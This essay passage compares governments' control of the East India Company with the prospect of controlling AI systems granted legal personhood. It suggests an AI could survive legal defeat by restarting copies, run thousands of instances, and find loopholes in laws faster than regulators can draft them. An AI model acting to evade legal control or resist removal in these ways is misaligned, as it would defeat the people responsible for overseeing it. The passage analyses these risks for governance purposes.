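A legal victory over an AI system would be less final than one over a company, because a copy of the system could be restarted. Parliament's dissolution of the East India Company could not be undone this way. Brakel (2026) notes in *Should AIs be people too?* that the Dutch East India Company, which in 1602 became one of the first modern companies with legal personhood, could act only as fast as its human officers, whereas an AI system could run thousands of copies of itself. Brakel adds that societies took centuries to refine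 and constrain corporate personhood, and are still dealing with its consequences.

These cases also involved only humans. Ministers could read the Company's accounts, hire its former officials and guess what its directors would do next, but the Company still defeated them in 1783. An AI system much more capable than the people trying to control it might find loopholes in a law while they were still drafting it.

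Governments that took back power rarely had to replace the people who did the work. After 1858, most of the East India Company's clerks and soldiers stayed in India and took orders from the Crown. An AI system is both the institution and its staff, so a government that removed it would lose both unless developers could retrain it to take orders again.
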